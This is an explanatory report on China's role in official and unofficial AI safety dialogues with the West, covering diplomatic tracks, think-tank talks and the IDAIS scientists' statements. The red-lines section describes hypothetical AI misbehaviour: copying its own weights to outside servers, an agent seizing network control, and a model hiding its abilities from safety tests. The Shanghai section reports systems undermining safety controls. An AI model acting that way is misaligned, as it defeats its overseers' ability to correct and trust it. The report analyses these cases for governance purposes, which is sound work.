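# China in international AI safety talks: official and unofficial channels, arms-control precedents, and the problems of verification and trust

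## Frontier risk, kinds of diplomatic channel, and what was open in 2023

Since 2019, and much more often since 2023, Chinese officials, scientists and policy experts have met Western counterparts to discuss the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these talks are between governments, at summits or in the United Nations. Others bring together scholars, retired officials and company staff, often privately and in a third country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists who began voicing concern in the late 2010s.

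By the end of 2023 several channels existed, most of them less than a year old. The new ones had produced a declaration that both Washington and Beijing signed, some expert statements, and a promise of talks between the two governments. None had given participants a right to inspect another country's laboratories, or a method for doing so. Washington had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so the two countries were already competing openly over AI when the new talks began.

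### What the talks are about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 focused on such models, as did *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024). Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and takes part in several of the dialogues. Its report placed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 inside the frontier and GPT-3, then about four years old, outside it. The boundary moves with the technology, and all three models would fall far outside it today. The report also counted narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excluded autonomous weapons. The oldest of the US-China expert dialogues on AI deals largely with military questions, so it overlaps only in part with frontier AI as the report defines it.

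In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) sorts the risks into three groups taken from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS runs one of the dialogues.

- *Misuse*: somebody uses a working model to do harm, for instance to attack a power grid through its computers or to develop a biological weapon.
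- *Malfunction*: the system itself goes wrong, though nobody intended harm. The extreme case is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.
- *Systemic effects*: harm comes from the spread of AI through society, even where each system works as its makers meant it to. Xiao's examples are employment, education and the protection of children.

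"Frontier risk" usually refers to severe harm of the first two kinds. Job losses also come up in the talks, but few people would see them as a reason to hold talks.

Xiao's first group covers only misuse "by nonstate actors", which leaves out anything one government might do to another with the same tools. This is probably deliberate, and it suits both governments, which can agree that terrorists should not have AI help with pathogens but are not keen to discuss their own cyber operations. Malfunction is harder to separate from relations between states. As Xiao points out, a false warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could look like a deliberate attack to the other side, which might have little time to find out otherwise.

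Discussions of this subject face a translation problem because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. *The State of AI Safety in China* uses "AI safety" for the harm that AI systems may cause through accidents and misuse, and "AI security" for the protection of the systems themselves against attack. Some subjects, such as the use of a model to mount cyberattacks, belong to both. Where the context does not make the meaning of *anquan* clear, Concordia AI translates it as "safety/security".

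A draft standard from October 2023 shows how much the word *anquan* can cover. In it, TC260, the Chinese standards committee for information security, proposed basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, the draft contained 31 items, including content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination and breaches of commercial rules. Developers would have to check 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, of which 96 per cent had to pass, and put 1,000 test questions to the model, with a pass rate of at least 90 per cent. The final version of February 2024 mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but attached no concrete measures to them. So a Chinese official who endorses AI *anquan* may be thinking of loss of control, stolen data or political content on a chatbot.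 A Western listener who hears only "safety" can easily read more into the statement than the official meant.

### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify talks into numbered tracks according to who takes part. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reserves "Track 1" for official negotiations by high-level government and military representatives. "Track 2" involves only people outside government, who build relationships and work out ideas that officials may later take up. "Track 1.5" mixes serving officials with former officials and policy experts. The serving officials usually attend in a private capacity, so their presence does not make the meeting official (Guest and Williams 2024, *Topics for track IIs*).

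Only Track 1 talks can commit a state, for example when ministers sign a declaration or open a line of communication between two agencies. But everything an official says in these talks counts as a position, so officials tend to say what their governments have already cleared. On a subject as new as frontier AI, there may be no cleared position. Official talks also stop when relations sour. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, see unofficial meetings as most useful in those periods, because they can keep some communication going.

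Experts can float an idea, watch the reaction and later deny that it came from anyone in power. The Wire China (2024) reported an example from outside AI. In early November 2023, half a dozen of America's most senior retired officers, including a former head of the National Security Agency, met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to probe China's readiness before President Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping the following week, so no official would have been rebuffed if the answer had been discouraging.

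The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case for its AI dialogue with Tsinghua. Its *From Geneva* (2026) claims that such talks can explore issues before governments have fully developed their positions. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, also from Brookings, adds that both sides worked discreetly, partly so that their governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted the stronger claim that AI would probably not have been among the results of the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023 without the Track 2 talks before it. This is plausible, since officials rarely invent an agenda on a technical subject from nothing. But evidence of this kind is testimony, much of it from people who organise such meetings, and there is no way to test what the summit would have produced without them.

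Deniability also has drawbacks. A statement that binds nobody is easy to sign, but a government that dislikes it can ignore it. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also worry that experts who compare safety methods may pass on knowledge that improves a rival's models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to steer a model's behaviour during training and makes the model both safer and more useful to its owner. Participants might also reveal how advanced their country's systems are, either by accident or because they believe openness builds trust.

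Guest and Williams don't conclude that the talks should stop, and they list subjects that carry little of this danger. These include lessons from regulation, how an accident could become a catastrophe, and "red lines", meaning capabilities or behaviour that no AI system should be allowed to reach. The list is more about governance than engineering, and the technical work it includes is mostly on safety methods that do little to make a model more capable.

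### Who speaks for China

Four Chinese government bodies come up again and again in these talks.

- The Foreign Ministry represents China in international discussions of AI governance.
- The Cyberspace Administration controls online content, oversees data security and runs the registration system that generative AI services must pass.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, leads the ethics review of science, and has sent vice ministers to the international AI summits.
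- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and oversees a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, that works on AI testing.

All four Chinese agencies sent people to the talks between the US and China in Geneva in May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). So did the state planning commission and the Communist Party's own foreign affairs office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, finds that China's Foreign Ministry can frame principles but lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the other agencies. Officials can commit a state, but in China's case the officials who do the talking may not control the institutions that would have to act.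 The same analysis finds a similar problem in Washington, where the people who know how to test models have little authority over them.

The Foreign Ministry fills the gap with outside experts, which blurs the line between Track 1 and Track 2. It relies heavily on Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's founding dean, Xue Lan, also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and the institute's honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister. In October 2023 Xue joined Western scientists in signing a paper that warned that people might irreversibly lose control of AI systems. He signed as a scholar, but because of his committee role, readers in Beijing were unlikely to see him as a private citizen.

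His position is not unusual. War on the Rocks, an American outlet on security policy, describes China's foreign-policy think tanks as integral parts of the party-state that write background studies, host Track 1.5 meetings and send reports to ministries. The Chinese partner in one general US-China dialogue is the Communist Party's Central Party School, and Aspen Strategy Group's *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue* records that Xi explicitly endorsed this arrangement. An older account from the Hoover Institution adds that Chinese hosts need central approval for a dialogue's topics and foreign participants.

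Some Western participants have government ties too. Colin Kahl, who introduced the Brookings-Tsinghua work at an event (transcript in Brookings 2025), had been an under secretary of defence in the Biden administration. Xiao and Zhu report that both think tanks invited official observers and sent summaries to their governments. But the Chinese participants' ties are closer. An American who has left office can criticise the administration at the next session and keep his job, while his Chinese counterpart works inside a system that approves the agenda.

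Observers draw fairly similar conclusions from this. MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), from a Berlin institute that studies China, finds that open discussion has become rarer but still recommends contact, provided that Europeans are realistic about whom they are meeting. CSEP's *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, which advises Indian experts, goes a little further, arguing that even delegates who recite a set narrative reveal what the Party cares about and can carry signals when official relations are tense. Closeness to the state makes a Chinese expert a worse source of independent opinion but probably a better messenger.

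### The channels at the end of 2023

The table lists the main channels in order of age. It includes the US-China government dialogue, which the two presidents had agreed to hold but which had not yet begun.

| Name | Track | First meeting | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN and G20 discussions | 1 | From 2019 | Member governments | AI principles, ethics, military use |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | 2 | October 2019 | Think-tank experts, former officials | AI and international security |
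| US-China digital economy dialogue | 2 | Sixth round: December 2023 | Former officials, scholars, industry | AI, data, finance, semiconductors |
| Geneva company meetings | 2 | July 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Chinese experts | Risks of AI |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 2 | October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists | Frontier risk |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1 | November 2023 | 28 countries, the EU, companies | Frontier AI |
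| US-China government dialogue | 1 | None yet | The two governments | Risks of advanced AI |

The sources for these details vary in quality. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) gives the starting date of its own project with Brookings, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2024) gives the date of the December meeting on the digital economy. The Geneva company meetings were secret, and public knowledge of them comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, as relayed in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. A short article by Tsinghua authors on the website China-US Focus gives little more than the starting year of the earlier exchanges in the United Nations and the G20.

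Frontier risk was still a minor subject in unofficial dialogues with China. By May 2024 Concordia AI had counted eight unofficial dialogues between China and the West since 2022 that focused on AI, and only two of those dealt mainly with frontier safety. Between China and the United States alone there were at least forty unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Participants in the AI dialogues were mostly specialists in foreign policy and the military, with fewer scientists, company representatives or biosecurity experts. General dialogues could also cover AI. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) that one such series began in 2023 and had AI on the agenda of its third session, in August 2026.

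The signatories at Bletchley, who included both the United States and China (Siddiqui et al., 2025), resolved to support a research network and keep up a global dialogue. Better drafting would not have made these commitments verifiable, because neither contains anything to inspect. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, any parallel statements the two governments might make about AI would probably have the same problem, and expert meetings on practical cases were more promising. Even a government that wanted to check compliance would have struggled to decide who should do it. As late as mid-2026, the Asia Society analysis found no agency in either country with both the skill to evaluate a frontier model and the authority to act on the result.

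## Think-tank dialogues between Chinese and Western security experts

The oldest US-China dialogue on AI began in October 2019, when Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS brought together experts on technology and national security. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. The Americans included John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count fourteen rounds up to June 2026.

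### How the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue works

The teams met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and continued through the pandemic and a change of US president. In April 2024 Ryan Hass, a former White House official on China, and Colin Kahl described for Brookings the views the two sides had come to share. Both sides held that weapons using AI should respect the legal principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (don't cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain), and should stay under "appropriate" human oversight or control. These points were easy to accept because the legal principles already bind both militaries, and each can decide for itself how much oversight is appropriate.

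The teams also began a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. For each term they compared the definitions that agencies of the two governments had already published, without trying to write a common one. A negotiator can use the comparison to check, before signing anything, whether a Chinese text on "autonomous weapons systems" covers the same machines as an American one. CISS has since listed three reports on terminology.

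Experts in unofficial talks on military AI have also worked through case studies and simulations, and a commentary on China-US Focus rates the simulations as especially valuable. The Brookings-Tsinghua participants have published some of the situations that worry them. One is Xiao's case of a malfunction mistaken for an attack. In another, a deepfake video made in one country starts to circulate in the other, and Hass and Kahl ask whom a government should call.

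The dialogue's best-known idea is that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both teams agreed on this by April 2024. The agreement leaves open what AI may do before that decision, in the sensors, computers and communication links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. For example, a president could make the final decision himself but order a launch because an AI system wrongly detected incoming missiles.

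Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, addresses this gap in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants both sides to weigh its possible benefits too. He proposes breaking weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risk at each one, and only then looking for red lines that both sides could accept. He would also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, and would extend it to other strategic weapons once experts had worked out which ones. But he advises against rushing into substantive military talks, because neither side is likely to be open about its nuclear forces soon.

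### The 2026 work on non-state actors

In January 2026 members of both delegations published essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The lead essay, by Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, contains three proposals for the two governments:

- common safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on what they will output about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons, so that an attacker cannot simply pick whichever country's models are less strict
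- exchange of information on attempted misuse, such as the prompts used, the model's answers and the people probably involved
- emergency lines, formal and informal, for cases such as an attack by a private group that makes it look as if a government was responsible

The guidelines would work best for models that a company runs on its own computers. As MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so users can download them and remove their safeguards without the developer's knowledge. Exchanging prompts and answers could cause the kind of leak that Guest and Williams warned about, because the examples most useful to the other side's investigators might also show how capable a model is.

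Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports the proposals but doubts they are enough. Laboratories and computers are harder to count than nuclear weapons, which depended on large, distinctive sites, and governments have never agreed on how to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He expects results only if the major powers stop aiming these technologies at one another, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a way to live together.

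Qi Haotian, one of two Chinese participants who also replied, thinks the worst dangers arise when several risks combine. For example, an AI tool for designing organisms is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. He would start small, with each country separately adopting safeguards on AI's chemical and biological outputs, and would reject any scheme that held back poorer countries' development.

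Zheng Lefeng compares the problem with the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments slowed by controlling scarce materials, holding states responsible for their companies and citizens, and treating nuclear terrorism as unacceptable. Zheng thinks controls on materials will not work for AI, because it is cheap and already in commercial use everywhere. He wants the two countries to agree on a few red lines and then take them to the United Nations. He acknowledges that the subject is manageable because neither country would have to limit its own AI development.

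Misuse of AI by non-state actors was then on the agenda of two other dialogues, which CISS held in Munich in February 2026 with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (roughly, "Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"; Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) followed in March and includes chapters by Qi and Zheng. CISS and the Centre had already run four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 (Tsinghua CISS, *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue*, 2026).

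Other dialogues publish more of their results jointly. The US-China dialogue on the digital economy, which held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025, issues a consensus text with a list of the delegates (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025)). Brookings and CISS have mostly published separate reports, so readers can compare the two sides' arguments but can't always tell what the participants as a whole accepted.

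### The company meetings in Geneva

Few people from the companies that build frontier models took part in these dialogues, but scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation better known for its work in conflict regions, convened them (The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*). The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, according to DailyAI.

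The American side could describe how a company tests a model before release, but no one on the Chinese side did that job at a large developer. Participants said that the meetings let them discuss the technology's risks and encourage investment in safety research (Il Sole 24 Ore). The newsletter Ben's Bites reported that American, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings, which suggests that the officials at least tolerated them. These accounts all retell one Financial Times story, so their agreement does not corroborate it, and Ben's Bites misdates the meetings to 2022.

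### Concordia AI and the number of dialogues

Concordia AI has been a more public go-between. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, handed out its 2023 report on AI safety in China at the Bletchley summit. Concordia also briefed more than a dozen organisations on the report, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies (*The State of AI Safety in China*). The report gave Western companies and think tanks an English guide to Chinese laboratories, regulations and expert opinion that few of them could have put together themselves.

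Concordia AI also brings people to China. The programme of its forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, the directors of two Chinese laboratories, and two Chinese members of a UN advisory body (Concordia AI). Bengio returned for the 2026 forum, where Xue Lan also spoke and the subjects included open-weight models and self-improving AI systems. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered the US-China talks in three successive briefs between 10 September and 15 October 2026.

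China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay from a University of California San Diego contest, names Concordia as one of the "bridging organizations" in a research network. The essay argues that joint work on AI governance grew while cooperation between the two governments broke down.

Concordia also keeps the most widely quoted count of unofficial dialogues. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia counted twelve "Track IIs" on AI safety between China and the West, but he did not name them. Concordia's earlier count of eight came from a database dated May 2024, which is too old to account for the later number. The difference between the counts may not reflect growth, because the eight were dialogues on AI in general, while Kimmel describes the twelve as talks on AI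 safety.

### Did the experts prepare the official talks?

Several accounts credit the experts with influencing official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings helped lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, claims more broadly that joint statements from unofficial dialogues have "informed" official negotiations. Such a general claim is hard to test. Better evidence comes from specific ideas that appeared first among the experts and later in government statements.

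The experts' position and the governments' later statements match most clearly on human control of nuclear weapons. Hass and Kahl published the teams' shared position in April 2024, and Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle that November. But MacCarthy and Schonander think that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and that the two negotiated only when and where to say so. If they are right, the experts may have discovered that the governments' positions matched, but they did not create either of them.

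A second match came in 2026. The essays on non-state actors appeared in January. After the Trump-Xi summit in May, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. But in April, between the essays and the summit, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call that announcement the turning point for restarting official talks. The risk that criminals might want such a model was clear without the essays. The essays could still have helped officials choose a framing that Beijing would accept, though Bessent's remark doesn't prove it.

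Ideas can also start with officials. In January 2024, China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at Davos about red lines that AI must not cross. That May, Guest and Williams recommended red lines as a subject for unofficial dialogues. The dates alone do not establish who influenced whom, either here or in cases where experts spoke first.

The first round of official talks weakens the strongest claims about the unofficial dialogue's influence. The experts had met nine times beforehand, yet Hass told a Brookings podcast in 2026 that the Geneva meeting was "shambolic" and that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. His account carries some weight because he helps organise the unofficial dialogue and has good reason to play up its influence. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests why the preparation did not carry over. The Foreign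 Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, and Beijing appears to have treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington. On that reading, the official channel opened because two presidents wanted something to cooperate on.

Over the following two years, the experts held several more rounds, but the official dialogue did not meet again, and only a summit revived it. This is further evidence that expert talks can continue without official ones, though they do not seem able to start them.

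The evidence of influence on institutions inside China is better. The Carnegie Endowment treats the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, as a case of international ideas about AI safety becoming established in a different political system. That influence came through many contacts over several years, so it can't be credited to any single dialogue.

Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work, to score twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for value and feasibility. Both groups broadly thought the topics valuable, but the former officials put the chance of a productive government dialogue above 50 per cent for only two: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about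 nearly every topic. With thirteen respondents, drawn mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, the poll is little more than a set of interviews. Still, it suggests that an idea can do well in an expert dialogue and then meet considerable doubt among the people who would have to negotiate it.

R. David Edelman, another American participant with government experience, makes a more modest claim on the same podcast as Hass. He says officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, so outsiders can explore where policies might overlap, and governments can ignore the result. The record fits this claim fairly well. The experts probably gave officials a tested list of subjects and some shared vocabulary, but the decision to talk came from elsewhere.

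### Whether Chinese participants can disagree with Beijing

Critics doubt that Chinese participants in these dialogues can explore ideas freely. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks on catastrophic risk but warns that the Communist Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies. It adds that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. If Chinese experts are constrained in this way, their agreement with American experts may show only that Beijing did not object.

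The published essays partly support this. O'Hanlon suggests confederation or commonwealth as ways for China and Taiwan to coexist, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese delegate publishing the same suggestions. Xiao calls on Washington to change its mindset and asks nothing comparable of Beijing. Zheng blames the lack of results from the Geneva talks partly on US domestic politics and does not mention China's. But the Chinese essays do more than repeat official positions. Zheng calls the two presidents' agreement on nuclear weapons "largely symbolic", and Sun's argument against a complete ban on AI in nuclear command gives details that the presidents' statement left out.

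The organisers reply that the dialogue never depended on independence or trust. Edelman says it rests on mutual interest, since both countries fear that AI could push them into a conflict neither wants. He also reports hearing from Beijing that the technology is moving faster than the Chinese government can keep up with, which he considers an important admission. This answers part of the objection, because two governments can share an interest in avoiding an accident even if every delegate on one side has cleared his remarks beforehand.

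It does not help with subjects on which Beijing has no position, or has one it would rather not discuss. A delegate who cannot speculate has little to offer on these subjects, yet the organisers say unofficial talks are meant to explore them early. The glossary avoided this difficulty because its entries started from definitions that both governments had already published. Sun's plan to go through nuclear command step by step would be a much harder test, since Chinese participants would have to discuss how their own country's system might fail.

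## The International Dialogues on AI Safety among scientists

Computer scientists hold their own meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which focus more on frontier risk than on military uses of AI. The group met five times between October 2023 and April 2026 and published a joint statement in English and Chinese each time. Readers can therefore see what the Chinese participants signed, which is rarely possible with the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

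Four professors started the series. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio came from the Western side, and Andrew Yao (姚期智) and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) from the Chinese side. Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now runs the meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a safety research group, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

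IDAIS's website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists the signatories of the first four statements. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang among the signatories of the London statement.

| Meeting | Hosts | Some signatories from Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
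| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Andrew Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences; Zhang HongJiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Yao; Xue Lan; Fu Ying; Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yao; Xue Lan; Fu Ying; Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI; Lu Chaochao, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
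| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Xue Lan; Fu Ying; Wei Kai, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT); Zhu Yibo, co-founder of Stepfun |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin |

ByteDance did not attend the company meetings in Geneva, but its head of research signed the scientists' statement in Beijing a few months later. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the statements in Venice and Shanghai. The scientists' meetings thus included some company staff, who were mostly missing from the security dialogues.

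### Ditchley Park and the idea of red lines

The Ditchley signatories published their statement on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese. The scientists asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and have independent auditors examine frontier developers. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

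They also called for red lines but did not yet name any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Shutting down every copy of an open-weight model is nearly impossible, because nobody knows who has downloaded it.

The English version states that AI "may pose" an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while the Chinese version states that it will (将). The difference could be loose translation, though one might expect a text for Chinese readers to soften the warning rather than strengthen it.

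### The five Beijing red lines

The group named five red lines in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories gave almost no examples of what would cross these lines, so the examples below are illustrations.

- *Autonomous replication or improvement*: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A model that could move its own parameters to an outside server and run there unasked would cross the line. So would one that could build an equally capable successor without permission. If a person approved a successor but the AI did all the work, the case would be unclear, because the wording requires human assistance as well.
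- *Power seeking*: no system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. Suppose somebody asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to tidy a database, and it gives itself control of the whole network. That looks undue, but the signatories did not define the word.
- *Assisting weapon development*: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. An evaluator could compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. How large a difference counts as substantial is left open.
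- *Cyberattacks*: no system should be able to carry out, autonomously, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. A model that could break into a hospital's network and disable it with nobody directing the steps would qualify. One that only writes malicious code for a human attacker would not.
- *Deception*: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it can or would cross the other lines. An example would be a model that recognises every safety test and hides its hacking skills each time. A single false answer would not be enough.

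The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a developer could breach them before any harm occurred, while the one on power seeking forbids an action, which may only be discovered once the system is in use. The red line on deception is the hardest to enforce, because a model that was good enough at deceiving would pass the tests for the other red lines.

To enforce these limits, the signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. Each country's rules would undergo an international audit, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. This is ambitious because the governments that control the largest markets would have to submit to the audit themselves.

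On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Financial Times, as relayed in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. Neither account reports any commitment by the officials.

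### The Venice proposals

In Venice the group worked on how to keep developers from crossing the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

To prepare for emergencies, each state would first give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI accidents. These authorities would then meet in an international body and agree on a minimum set of measures. Developers would register their models and report incidents, and governments would prepare contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger an agreed response. The body could later set standards for checking compliance.

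The safety assurance framework would set thresholds some way below the red lines. A developer would test its model for dangerous abilities. If the results stayed below the threshold, limited testing would be enough. If they exceeded it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check the developer's claims, and a state could forbid further training or release until independent experts approved. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut a model down if somebody used it in conditions its safety case did not cover.

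The third proposal was that governments and philanthropists around the world fund research on verification, so that states could check safety claims without seeing a company's secrets. The signatories mentioned audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips.

The published versions of this statement differ slightly. In the IDAIS text, the new research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version reproduced in Gardels (2024), *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, sets the target at a third. For a safety case, the IDAIS text requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, while the other version asks developers to show transparently that the probability of harm is low.

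### Shanghai on deception, London on misuse

Deception, the last item on the Beijing list, became the main subject in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety controls. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had described such risks as mostly in the future.

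The scientists again asked developers for safety assurance, and added a call for systems that are safe by design instead of made safe afterwards. They also wanted global red lines on what AI systems do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The Beijing wording had mostly concerned what systems are able to do. Restricting behaviour instead is sensible if systems already have some of the forbidden abilities, but it gives regulators less warning.

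The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced a joint text. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang: Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") reproduces it in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they thought biological misuse would follow soon after. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response.

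The London requests are much more specific than the earlier ones:

- Governments and developers should set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A legal compact should back these thresholds, because voluntary promises are not enough.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them.
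- Developers of open-weight models should remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.
- Governments should make companies that synthesise DNA and other nucleic acids screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Like the Brookings-Tsinghua essays of January 2026, the London text focuses on misuse by non-state actors. It does not mention red lines, and it mentions loss of control only in the closing paragraph, as one of the later risks for which the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

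The English text defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking company working under a state contract could therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The figures in the closing appeal also differ, with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake in the English text and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

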